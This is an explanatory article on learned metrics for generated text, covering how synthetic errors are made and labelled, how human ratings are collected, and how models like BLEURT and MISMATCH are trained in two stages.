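# Learned metrics for generated text, trained on synthetic errors and human ratings

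## What a text metric does and how its agreement with people is measured

An automatic text metric is a program that gives machine-generated text a numerical score for quality. Developers of translation, summarisation and dialogue systems use metrics to decide which of two versions of a system writes better. Human judges are still more reliable, but they are expensive and too slow for a team that changes its system every day.

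Most metrics compare a candidate, which is the machine's output, with a reference, which is a text that counts as correct, usually because a person wrote it. The earliest widely used metrics counted shared words. A newer family consists of neural networks that learn to score text. Some of these train in two steps, first on synthetic errors, which a program inserts into good text so that the developers know in advance what is wrong, and then on scores that people gave to real output. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is an early example of this approach, and *MISMATCH* (2023) works with a list of named error types. These metrics use synthetic errors because word counting fails in a particular way and there are too few human ratings to learn from.

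### One reference, two candidates

Take the reference "The museum is open to visitors on the last day of the year." One system writes "You can visit the museum on New Year's Eve", which is correct. Another writes "The museum is not open to visitors on the last day of the year", which would send people home. A useful metric has to put the first candidate above the second. The three classic overlap metrics work like this:

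- BLEU, from translation, counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n words, usually one to four) also occur in the reference, and marks down candidates that are too short.
- ROUGE, from summarisation, counts mainly in the other direction: how many of the reference's n-grams turn up in the candidate.
- chrF counts in both directions, with runs of up to six characters in place of words. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, combines precision P and recall R as (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), and β = 2 gives recall the greater weight.

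All three metrics score the false museum candidate above the correct one. The false candidate shares 13 of its 14 words and 7 of its 11 four-word runs with the reference, for a BLEU of about 0.78 out of 1. The correct one shares only "the", "museum" and "on", and no three-word runs, so its BLEU is zero. On single words, ROUGE counts all 13 words of the reference in the false candidate and 3 in the correct one. chrF scores the paraphrase slightly higher for the "visit" inside "visitors", but far too little to change the order. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, where the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU is higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars".

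### From overlap to a learned score

Encoders made the paraphrase half of the problem much easier. An encoder is a neural network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known encoder on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked out 15% of the tokens, hid most of these, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. The same word therefore gets different vectors in different sentences, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. BERT is also useful for metrics because it can process two texts together as one sequence. A special marker at the front of the sequence yields a single vector for the whole pair, and a developer can attach one small output layer to that vector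 for a new task.

BERTScore uses the token vectors directly, without any human ratings. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities, so "imported" can get credit for matching "foreign".

A learned metric is a function f(reference, candidate) → rating whose parameters are fitted to examples that people have scored. In BLEURT, the function is BERT plus one linear layer. The predicted rating is Wv + b, where v is BERT's vector for the pair and W and b are fitted in training. A reference-free metric takes the source text instead of the reference, which in translation is called quality estimation. Some recent models can do both jobs. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, which accepts the source, the reference or both.

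Metrics have more trouble with the word "not". In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) attribute this to the encoders, which give the word too little weight. In their example, BLEURT-20, a later BLEURT model, gave a score of 0.67 to a sentence that both paraphrased and negated its reference, when the score should have been near 0. So an encoder and a set of human ratings are not enough by themselves, and it also matters which errors the training examples contain.

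### How people rate text

Translation evaluation mostly uses three protocols. Much of the evidence on metrics comes from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which collects human ratings and tests metrics against them.

In Direct Assessment (DA), a rater gives each translation one number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained professional marks every error span and assigns it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. A minor error generally adds 1 point to the penalty and a major error adds 5, so a translation with two major errors and one minor error has a penalty of 11. The formula does not adjust for length. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that duplicating both a text and its translation doubles the penalty, although the quality has not changed.

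Their own protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), is a compromise. The rater marks error spans as minor or major, without categorizing the errors, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. In one example, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb that means typing something in, and the rater gave the translation 70. Another translation, which turned collards into cabbages and chard into lard, got 17.

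The newest variant shows the rater several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also ties the scale to descriptions. A score of 85 or more means the text needs little or no proofreading, and 20 or less means it needs a new translation. WMT (2026) adopted contrastive ESA as the gold standard for this year's test of metrics.

Outside translation, raters more often score each quality on a separate scale. For summaries, these qualities usually include coherence (whether the sentences form an ordered whole), consistency (whether the facts match the source) and fluency (whether each sentence is well written). A metric that outputs a single number can agree well with raters on fluency and badly on consistency, and an average over the scales can hide this difference.

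### Why ratings run short

MQM is the most informative protocol and the most expensive. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to about ten times as much as a DA segment, because the experts charge up to twice the rate and every error takes time to mark and classify. As a result, the public WMT data that Juraska and colleagues used has MQM scores for only seven language pairs, compared with nearly 50 for DA. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) reports 71 seconds of work per marked error, and 31 when software fills in likely errors beforehand. Contrastive ESA with three translations on the screen cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Both methods still require a person to go through every text.

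The ratings are also noisy. In the main trial of contrastive ESA, two professionals differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on the same translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors that highly skilled translators found.

Human ratings also become outdated. Sellam and colleagues warn that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019, because the systems have improved and their mistakes have changed. Some failures also hardly occur in the rated data, so Juraska and colleagues still add synthetic examples to their training set, including fluent translations unrelated to the source.

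Synthetic errors are useful because a program can cheaply produce millions of them, including rare kinds, and label each one automatically based on the change it made. These labels don't show how much an error matters to readers. Dropping an adjective may be trivial in one sentence but ruin another. Only human ratings provide that information, so they are added in a second stage.

### Correlation, and what a tau of 0.30 means

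To test a metric, researchers use it to score texts that people have already rated, then compute how well the two lists of numbers agree. Three coefficients are standard, and all run from −1 to 1.

Pearson's r measures how closely the metric's scores and the human ratings follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the texts. Kendall's tau compares the texts two at a time. Without ties, tau = (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters order the same way and D is the number they order differently.

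Suppose people score four texts at 90, 70, 50 and 20, and a metric gives them 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Four texts make six pairs. The metric reverses the top two texts and orders the other five pairs as people did, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. On the same numbers, Spearman's rho is 0.80 and Pearson's r is 0.92. The same metric will therefore tend to look better in a paper that reports r than in one that reports tau. Pearson's r is also sensitive to outliers. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, added one extreme point to a noisy set of scores, and r jumped to 0.99 while tau was 0.82.

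Tau has the advantage of converting easily to pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + tau) / 2, which gives 83% for the example above. A tau of 0.30, which is respectable for single sentences, means 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Single texts and whole systems

Segment-level agreement measures how well a metric matches human judgments of individual texts. System-level agreement measures whether the metric ranks systems as people do when each system's scores are averaged over a test set. The two can differ widely. On Czech–English translation in the WMT data of 2018, Zhang and colleagues report a system-level r of 0.97 for BLEU. On single sentences from the same year and language pair, Sellam and colleagues measured a tau of 0.20 for the sentence version of BLEU, which means it ordered about six pairs in ten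 as people did. Averaging over a test set cancels most of the noise, and there were only five systems to rank.

Segment-level agreement also depends on how the texts are grouped. Some studies pool all the texts, while others compare only translations of the same source sentence and then average the results over sentences. Pooling also raises a metric's measured agreement if it can tell easy sentences from hard ones, an ability that is of little use for choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

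### Ties and near-ties

Good systems often produce translations without any errors, and MQM gives all of these the same score. In WMT's 2022 English–German ratings, Deutsch and colleagues found that 53% of the pairs were ties. That year's leading learned metrics, which output long decimals, tied on about 1% of pairs. LLM judges, which are general language models prompted for a rating, tied far more often, and one that used GPT-4 tied on about 70% of pairs. The older versions of tau give no credit for a correct tie, and some of them penalize every tie the metric produces.

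Deutsch and colleagues proposed a pairwise accuracy that gives metrics credit for predicting ties. It is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters order alike, plus the number that both tie, divided by all pairs. They illustrate it with six texts that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and misses all six ties. The usual tau is about equal for the two, at 0.78 and 0.77, while pairwise accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

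Some metrics almost never give two texts the same score. For these, tie calibration treats any score difference below a threshold as a tie, using the threshold that maximises accuracy. The best threshold can vary a lot between data sets, so researchers recalculate it on each test set.

An uninformative metric can now score above 50%. On the English–German data, a dummy metric that gives every text the same score reached 53.4%, and the best real metric reached 60.5%. The rule (1 + tau) / 2 does not apply to these figures.

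At the system level, exact ties are rare but near-ties are common, and plain pairwise accuracy gives a metric either full credit or none even when two systems are nearly tied. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted the same year. For each pair of systems, the method shuffles the scores between the two systems 1,000 times and records how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the real one. That share is a p-value. Near 0 the first system is clearly better, near 1 it is clearly worse, and at 0.5 the scores favor neither system. One p-value is computed from the human scores and one from the metric's, and the pair contributes 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|.

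If human ratings clearly favor one system (0.01) and the metric's scores favor the same system only weakly (0.40), the pair counts as 0.61 instead of 1. If neither the ratings nor the scores distinguish the two systems, the pair counts in full. The finer scale also makes it easier to tell metrics apart. On the 2022 English–German data, plain accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while the soft version gave each metric a different value.

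The realistic maximum for each of these measures is below 1 because the human scores also contain errors. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends that organisers estimate this maximum and publish it with the results, so that readers can see how much metrics could still improve.

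## How synthetic errors are made and labelled

A synthetic training example consists of a good text, a damaged copy and a label. The good text serves as the reference and the damaged copy as the candidate. Developers choose how to damage the text and what to put in the label, and the two choices are largely independent. For instance, the label for a wrong number can be "number error", a penalty of 5 points or a set of scores from older metrics.

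### The thirteen mismatch types

*MISMATCH* begins with a list of 13 ways a candidate can differ from its reference. The right-hand column of the table shows which human ratings each error should affect. These ratings come from seven tasks, and some make sense for only one task. For example, answerability applies to generated questions, and data coverage applies to texts that describe a set of facts.

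| Error type | Reference → candidate | Ratings it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar or usage | Two paintings are → Two painting is | Fluency |
| Predicate | John entered the kitchen → found the kitchen | Answerability, relevance, making sense |
| Entity | A dog chased a cat → a rat | Relevance, correctness, thoroughness, informativeness, referential clarity |
| Order of events | Arrest, then prison → prison, then arrest | Coherence, answerability, making sense, repetition |
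| Hyponym or hypernym | Mechanical engineering → architectural science | Informativeness |
| Number | Four apples → six apples | Correctness, thoroughness |
| Place or time | South Chicago → south Chile | Correctness, thoroughness |
| Attribute | Two small dogs → two big dogs | Correctness, thoroughness |
| Question | Did you take the dog? → When did you take the dog? | Answerability |
| Negation | Susan took the gift → did not take the gift | Adequacy |
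| Missing information | Bob drove to the hospital and saw a doctor → Bob saw a doctor | Adequacy, thoroughness, data coverage |
| Out of reference | Jack and Jane are friends → the same, plus "Jack plays football" | Adequacy, making sense, listening |
| Repetition | Tom met Sam at the party → the same, after "Tom went to the party" | Thoroughness, avoiding repetition, data coverage |

A hypernym is a broader term, as "vehicle" is for "car", and a hyponym is a narrower one. A fourteenth class, "no contradiction", covers candidates that match their reference, so the model doesn't have to assign an error class to every pair.

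This list is one of many possible. *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2023) reviewed existing error lists and found almost complete agreement that content errors divide into omissions, additions and substitutions, but less agreement about how to subdivide these. In the table, missing information is an omission, repetition and out-of-reference text are additions, and most of the other types are kinds of substitution. The borders between the kinds of substitution can be blurry. Architectural science is neither broader nor narrower than mechanical engineering, so the hypernym example could equally illustrate an entity or attribute error.

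### Templates and random damage

*MISMATCH* makes errors with templates, which are fixed rules that find a certain kind of word and change it. The rules for grammar errors break the agreement between subject and verb or drop stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). The rules for entity errors change a name or a gender, or reorder the objects. FactCC, an earlier model for checking summaries, was also trained on errors made by rules, such as swapped entities.

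The rules produced about 200,000 pairs, of which 160,000 were used for training. The original sentences come from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), WebNLG (short descriptions of database facts) and MSCOCO (photo captions). The model identified the correct error type for 98% of the held-out synthetic pairs. This is weak evidence about errors in real output, because the same templates produced the held-out pairs and the model may mostly have learned to recognise them.

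BLEURT's synthetic data is larger and less orderly. Sellam and colleagues first considered existing collections of related sentence pairs, but were concerned that these lack the omissions, repetitions and nonsensical substitutions that text generators produce. Instead, they took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and turned them into about 6.5 million variants, using three methods:

- **Mask-filling:** The program hides up to 15 tokens, either scattered or in one run, and BERT fills the gaps. BERT searches for a likely combination of words instead of filling each gap separately, which avoids results such as a row of commas.
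- **Back-translation:** One model translates the sentence into another language and a second model translates it back. This mostly yields paraphrases, along with some mistranslations of the kind that real systems make.
- **Word dropping:** The program deletes a random number of words, up to the whole sentence, from about 30% of the variants. This prepares the metric for truncated and empty output.

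No one chooses an error type in this process, and some of the variants contain no error. The developers therefore need a way to measure any damage afterwards.

### Edits that imitate real mistakes

Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, wanted to train a metric, SEScore, without any human ratings, and modelled its synthetic data on MQM annotation. Their program makes up to five edits to a sentence, one after the other. Each time, it picks one of four operations at random:

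- An insertion adds a word or a phrase, which a language model supplies.
- A deletion removes a short run of words.
- A replacement does both in the same place.
- A swap exchanges two words that are at most four positions apart.

The program keeps track of which words it has already edited and rejects any new edit that would overlap with them. Each error therefore remains in the final sentence, and the program can rate its severity separately. The program produced 120,000 damaged sentences in English and as many in German. Making 10,000 took half an hour on one graphics processor.

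When researchers trained the metric on one operation at a time, insertion helped less than deletion or replacement. They suspect that a language model with access to the whole sentence tends to insert something close in meaning, so few insertions are major errors.

The successor, SEScore2, takes its edits from other sentences that people wrote. *SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) uses an index of about 40 million English sentences from news and Wikipedia. For each original sentence, the program retrieves up to 128 similar ones and picks one at random, since the closest is often too similar to be useful. It then finds the insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the original into the retrieved sentence, selects five of these and applies a random subset. If the original is about a museum and the retrieved sentence is about a library, one possible edit replaces "museum"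 with "library", which gives a sentence that reads naturally but is wrong.

Taking more realistic edits from retrieved sentences, instead of inserting and replacing words at random, more than doubled the metric's correlation with human ratings of translations. Xu and colleagues explain that random words rarely fit their context, so a pretrained language model can already tell such sentences from good ones and has little to learn from them.

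### Errors written to order

A large language model can write an error of a given type into a given sentence, including types that are hard to express as a rule. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model that checks claims against a source document. The model outputs an error type, the evidence and a corrected sentence, so it isn't a metric in the narrow sense, but its training data has the same structure as a metric's.

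Their pipeline starts with a document. Language models write a claim that the document fully supports, and link each sentence of the claim to the sentences that support it. Another prompt names an error type and a strategy, and asks the model to analyse the original, make the change and justify it. There are nine strategies. Some are familiar, such as swapping an entity for another one from the same document. Others would be difficult to automate with templates:

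- Turning a prediction into a fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew".
- Merging two sentences so that one person gets credit for what two people did.
- Reversing the order of two events, or of a cause and its effect.
- Replacing a technical term with one that is too broad, for example by shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue".

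Each claim yields nine damaged versions, and the original stays in the data as a "No Error" sample. The training set has 15,660 samples in all.

A language model doesn't always make the error it was asked for, so some pipelines check the output. *FormalRx* (2026) is about translating mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can verify. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to insert errors into 17,000 correct statements, which produced about 70,000 damaged ones, but roughly 14,000 of these failed to compile. A second language model checked the rest and assigned the error types again, and 52,521 were kept. About a quarter of the damaged statements were unusable, even though Claude Sonnet 4 had detailed instructions and a list of error types.

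Some developers specify an amount of damage instead of a type. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) prompts for a level between a good paraphrase and a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, and uses the results to test metrics, not to train them. For summaries, the damaged version must also stay within 10% of the reference's length and contain no grammatical errors. Rules like these would be useful for training data too, because they prevent a metric from just learning that short or clumsy texts are bad.

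### Labels for type and severity

The simplest label is the error type, but it leaves out severity, which varies widely among the rated questions in *MISMATCH*. One candidate asks when co-teachers work together, while the reference asks how. The model classified this as a question error, yet the human rating for answerability was a perfect 1. Another candidate omits the name of the director whose films it asks about, and its rating was 0.2.

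SEScore estimates severity with an entailment model, which outputs the probability that one sentence follows from another. Write ρ(a, b) for the probability that b follows from a, and let zᵢ₋₁ and zᵢ be the sentence before and after edit i. The penalty for the edit is

- −1 (minor) if ρ(zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ) and ρ(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁) are both at least 0.9
- −5 (major) otherwise

and the label is the sum over all edits. These are the MQM weights with a minus sign. In one example from Xu and colleagues, four edits add up to −12, which means that two were major and two minor.

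The test has to run in both directions to catch omissions. "The museum reopened on Monday after two years of repairs" entails "The museum reopened on Monday", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one. With an accurate entailment model, the test will therefore label almost any omission a major error, even if readers wouldn't miss the detail.

Even so, the severity labels probably help, though it is hard to tell by how much. When every edit counted as minor, SEScore's segment-level tau on Chinese–English translations from 2020 fell only from 0.261 to 0.234, but its system-level correlation dropped from 0.684 to −0.058. The system-level result is based on ten systems, however, and on English–German translations from 2021 the system-level correlation fell only from 0.629 to 0.608.

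To estimate the severity of an insertion or replacement, SEScore2 hides the new words and uses a multilingual language model to calculate how likely they are, given the rest of the sentence and its translation into another language. Suppose the Chinese source means "I like dogs", and an edit has changed "dogs" to "cats". Given the Chinese sentence and "I like" followed by a gap, the model should assign "cats" a very low probability. The error is major if the probability is under 0.1. For a deletion, SEScore2 uses TF-IDF, a standard weight that is high for words that are rare in other texts. The error is major if any deleted word has a high weight. Using both kinds of severity label instead of simply counting errors raised the correlation with human ratings by about 7% on news and 18% on talks.

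### Labels from other metrics and fixed scores

BLEURT's random variants have no error type, so Sellam and colleagues label each pair with nine signals from existing tools:

- BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore give three signals.
- Four more are back-translation likelihoods, via French and via German, in both directions.
- An entailment model gives the probabilities that the candidate follows from the reference, contradicts it or does neither.
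- A flag records whether the variant came from back-translation or mask-filling.

Some of the signals consist of several numbers, such as precision, recall and their combination, so each pair has 15 numbers in total.

The back-translation likelihood measures whether two sentences mean the same thing. For a reference z and a candidate z̃ with n tokens, the signal is log P(z̃ | z) / n, where P(z̃ | z) is the probability of getting z̃ by translating z into French and back. An exact calculation would sum over all possible French sentences, so the program uses only the most likely French translation of z and computes the probability of translating it into z̃. A good paraphrase should get a high value even if it shares few words with the reference.

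Fixed scores are much cruder. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes their use for the synthetic examples in an earlier MetricX model. On the MQM scale, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst, the reference gets 0 and a reference without its final punctuation gets 1. Empty, nonsensical, duplicated and unrelated translations all get 25. A translation with a missing sentence, or with 20–80% of its words cut from the end, gets between 5 and 25. Juraska and colleagues later left out the duplicated translations because the metric learned to detect duplication without these examples.

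Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, use a similar scheme for a reference-free metric that compares a translation with the original speech. Scores run from 0 for gibberish or an unrelated sentence to 1 for the correct translation. When they cut words or replace 40–60% of the tokens with random ones, the score is half the share of characters that remain unchanged. They halve it because such damage makes the text less fluent as well as less accurate.

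Krahn and Fosler-Lussier left out small edits because a formula can't measure how much a change of one or two words matters. The formula doesn't imitate human ratings well for large edits either. Their metric, HydraQE, has separate output layers for human ratings and for the scores of other metrics. When they also trained the human-rating layer on the synthetic examples, its scores agreed slightly less with human ratings.

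### Pseudo-labels from stronger models

A pseudo-label is a score that a stronger model gives to a text that nobody has rated. These texts are usually real machine output, so their errors are realistic, but the labels are guesses. Inserted errors have known labels but are less realistic.

For HydraQE, three translation systems produced German and Chinese candidates, and two large metrics, MetricX-24 and xCOMET, scored them against reference translations. HydraQE itself uses no reference. A MetricX-24 penalty x is converted to (25 − x) / 25, so that 1 is the best score.

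Language models can also provide these labels. *TQLite* (2026) uses a jury of several models to mark error spans in existing translations, and its main training set consists of the 99,214 examples on which the models agreed perfectly. This should remove many random mistakes, but it can't remove those that all the models share. Another problem is that language models are very sensitive to translation errors. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) therefore prompts for a severity with each error and leaves the least severe errors out of the training data. A metric trained on these labels was competitive on Chinese–English and English–German, though the experiment used only one training run per model.

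### One sentence with seven labels

The table below applies each method to the sentence "The museum reopened on Monday after two years of repairs." The sentence and the edits are invented. Where a label depends on a model's output, the table gives a plausible result.

| Method | Candidate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Template (MISMATCH) | The museum reopened on Monday after four years of repairs. | Number error |
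| Mask-filling (BLEURT) | The museum closed on Monday after two years of operation. | BLEU 0.58, single-word ROUGE 0.80, contradiction likely, and the other signals |
| Two edits (SEScore) | The museum reopened on Friday after two years of renovation. | −5 for the day and −1 for "renovation", total −6 |
| Edit from a similar sentence (SEScore2) | The library reopened on Monday after two years of repairs. | −5 |
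| Error written to order (InFi-Check) | The museum reopened on Monday before two years of repairs. | Discourse link error, with a justification and a correction |
| Truncation (HydraQE) | The museum reopened on Monday | 0.25 |
| Pseudo-label (HydraQE) | The museum opened again Monday after two years repairs. | 0.92, if MetricX-24 gives a penalty of 2 |

In the second row, the overlap scores are fairly high but the entailment model classifies the pair as a contradiction, so BLEURT has to learn that sentences can overlap and still contradict each other.

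The truncated sentence shows how arbitrary the labels are. It is fluent and true, and only lacks a detail. HydraQE's formula gives it 0.25 out of 1. SEScore deducts at most 5 points for a single deletion, on a scale that ends at −25, and a 5-point deduction would be 0.8 on HydraQE's scale. Both are reasonable ways to label a missing detail, but they can't both be close to a human rater's score.

### Harmless edits and double errors

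Both metrics can penalise harmless edits. In the SEScore row, "renovation" is a good substitute for "repairs", but the smallest penalty for an edit is −1, so the metric learns to mark down a correct paraphrase. In SEScore2, the probabilities of all the words that could fill a gap add up to 1, so at most ten single-token replacements can reach the threshold of 0.1. A harmless replacement can therefore count as a major error if there are many good synonyms or the replacement is a rare word.

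BLEURT is less exposed to this because it measures each variant after making it, so a good paraphrase can score well for meaning. To deal with the problem, Bai and colleagues have a language model check in two steps that each shortened technical term distorts the meaning and isn't just a paraphrase.

Other edits cause more than one error. If a template changes "two years" to "one years", it introduces a wrong number and a grammar mistake, but the label covers only the number. Deletions are especially unpredictable. Deleting "on Monday" from the museum sentence only makes it less informative, but deleting "reopened" also makes it ungrammatical. Xu and colleagues note that SEScore's deletions, which should imitate omissions, can also produce mistranslations and every kind of fluency error. This matters less for SEScore than it would for *MISMATCH*, because SEScore's label is a severity, not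 a type. When several error types apply, *FormalRx* chooses one by a fixed order of priority, which makes the labels consistent but still leaves the other errors unlabelled.

### Checking the data by hand

Manual checks of synthetic data tend to be small. For *InFi-Check*, experts reviewed 100 random training samples, with 95% agreement on whether the errors were valid. That is a good result, but if it holds for the whole training set, several hundred samples have a faulty error or label. People verified every sample in the separate test set, which has only 519.

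Checks are even smaller for languages with few resources. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write explanations of real errors in English–Malayalam translations, to train a metric. Two native speakers reviewed 20 of these explanations, mainly to choose the best prompt. *ACES* (2022), a collection of inserted errors for testing metrics, focuses its manual checks on the language pairs where the translation model was weakest.

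An error's presence is easier to check than its severity. SEScore's threshold of 0.9 agreed best with human severity ratings on a validation set. For SEScore2, Xu and colleagues wrote 50 examples by hand to find a suitable range for the thresholds, and the exact value made little difference. They also say that no data set can properly test severity labels. MQM annotations come closest, but they often mark several errors in the same sentence, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of one.

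## How a metric is trained on synthetic errors and then on human ratings

The form of a synthetic label largely determines how developers can use it in training. A label on the same scale as human ratings, such as a penalty of 25 for an unrelated translation, can go into the same training set as the ratings. Because a rating is a single number, the name of an error type or a set of 15 scores doesn't fit in that set. BLEURT and MISMATCH therefore train on the synthetic labels and the ratings in separate stages, while MetricX mixes a small share of synthetic examples into its training on ratings. All three start from a language model already pretrained on ordinary text.

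### BLEURT's synthetic stage

BLEURT feeds the reference and the candidate into BERT together and uses only the vector for the whole pair, v. In the larger of BLEURT's two versions, v has 1,024 numbers. Inside BERT, every token of one text can influence every token of the other, so v can reflect how the texts differ, for example that one has "closed" where the other has "reopened".

During synthetic pretraining, nine small output layers take v as their input, one for each of the nine signals. The prediction for signal k is

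τ̂ₖ = Wₖv + bₖ

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights and bₖ is a vector of constants, both fitted in training. The layer for BLEU outputs one number, and the layer for ROUGE outputs three.

Each layer has a loss, a number that is larger the further the prediction is from the label. For signals that are scores, the loss is the mean squared error

ℓₖ = ‖τₖ − τ̂ₖ‖² / |τₖ|

where τₖ is the label and |τₖ| is the number of values in it. Without the division, ROUGE would tend to count three times as much as BLEU. The entailment signal and the back-translation flag are classes, so their loss is cross-entropy. If one class is certainly correct, this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the layer gives to that class.

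Training minimises the weighted sum of these losses, averaged over all synthetic pairs:

L(synthetic) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ γₖ ℓₖ(τₖᵐ, τ̂ₖᵐ)

Here M is the number of pairs, m runs over the pairs, k runs over the nine signals, and γₖ is the weight of signal k. Sellam and colleagues tried a grid of values for the weights and kept those that worked best on held-out human ratings from WMT 2017. To limit the search, they used only three weights: one for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, one for the four back-translation likelihoods, and one for entailment and the flag. The synthetic stage therefore depends partly on human ratings, though three weights can't contain much information about them.

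### BLEURT's fine-tuning stage

For fine-tuning, a new linear layer predicts the rating from the same vector, ŷ = Wv + b, and training minimises

L(rating) = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where N is the number of rated pairs, yᵢ is the human rating of pair i and ŷᵢ is the prediction. The new layer has only 1,025 parameters (1,024 weights and one constant), but training continues to adjust all of BERT as well. The formula doesn't contain the synthetic labels, so fine-tuning could in principle undo some of what BERT learned from them.

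The synthetic stage takes 800,000 steps with 32 pairs each, or about four passes through the 6.5 million variants. Fine-tuning takes 40,000 steps. For the WMT 2017 test, Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated pairs and held out a tenth of them, so fine-tuning made about 265 passes through the rest. With so many passes, a model can memorise the ratings, so the program tests the metric on the held-out ratings every 1,500 steps and keeps the best version. By 2019 the training set had grown to 147,691 pairs, and the same number of steps made only about nine passes.

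Developers can also fine-tune a metric again for a new task. Sellam and colleagues adapted BLEURT to score descriptions of database facts by fine-tuning it on ratings of translations and then on ratings of such descriptions. They trained it separately for meaning, grammar and fluency.

### One candidate through both stages

The mask-filled sentence from the previous section, "The museum closed on Monday after two years of operation", has the reference "The museum reopened on Monday after two years of repairs". The table shows four of the nine signals used in synthetic pretraining for this pair. The predictions are invented, every weight γ is 1, and the scores are on their original scales, although BLEURT normalises them first.

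| Signal | Label | Early prediction | Loss | Late prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE, all three values | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 20% for contradiction | 1.61 | 90% for contradiction | 0.11 |
| Back-translation flag | No | 50% for "no" | 0.69 | 80% for "no" | 0.22 |
| Sum | | | 2.38 | | 0.35 |

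Most of the early loss comes from entailment. To reduce this loss, training has to change BERT so that v differs between a contradiction and a paraphrase, even when both share the same number of words with the reference.

Now suppose a translation system produces the same sentence and people rate it −1.2. The WMT ratings from 2017 are standardised, so 0 is average. The rating layer is still untrained and predicts 0.3, which gives a squared error of (−1.2 − 0.3)² = 2.25. The gradient of this error with respect to W is 2(ŷ − y)v, or 3v here, and training subtracts a small multiple of it from W. This lowers the prediction for the museum sentence and for every other pair with a similar vector.

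That is why the synthetic stage can make up for a shortage of ratings. If contradictions already have similar vectors, a few rated ones may be enough to lower the scores of many others, including those about subjects not in the rated data. After fine-tuning, the prediction might be −1.1. The user gets only this number, because the rating layer has replaced the nine others and BLEURT's output no longer shows that it detected a contradiction.

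### MISMATCH and its borrowed scores

*MISMATCH* describes a model that also uses BERT and trains in two stages, but BERT produces separate features for the reference and the candidate, 64 numbers for each. The model also uses the pair's scores on about two dozen existing metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE, chrF, the summary checker FactCC and BLEURT. It scales each score to between 0 and 1 and passes the scores through a Set Transformer, a neural network for inputs that have no order.

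A linear layer then takes all the features and, in the synthetic stage, predicts the error type. In the second stage, the output is a rating for each quality that people scored, and the rest of the network starts from the weights learned in the synthetic stage. The seven tasks share the synthetic stage, but each gets its own fine-tuned model. The number of rated examples ranges from 420 for dialogue to 240,287 for translation. A fifth of them are set aside for testing, which leaves only 336 dialogue examples for training. The paper doesn't give a loss function for either stage. The usual choices would be cross-entropy for the error types and squared error for the ratings.

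BLEURT uses older metrics only as labels during training. MISMATCH takes them as inputs, so they have to be computed for every new candidate, which can be slow. The computing times listed in the MISMATCH paper total about 40 hours. Two versions of ROUGE that compare word vectors account for nearly half of that, while BLEU took 47 seconds.

MISMATCH includes the scores because BERT's features should work best on texts similar to the training data, whereas a rule such as counting shared words works on any text. Unlike such a rule, BLEURT has already learned from human ratings of translations, so MISMATCH gets some information from human ratings before its own fine-tuning begins. Comparing the two metrics on translation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using error types instead of BLEURT's signals.

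### Which metric gave which score

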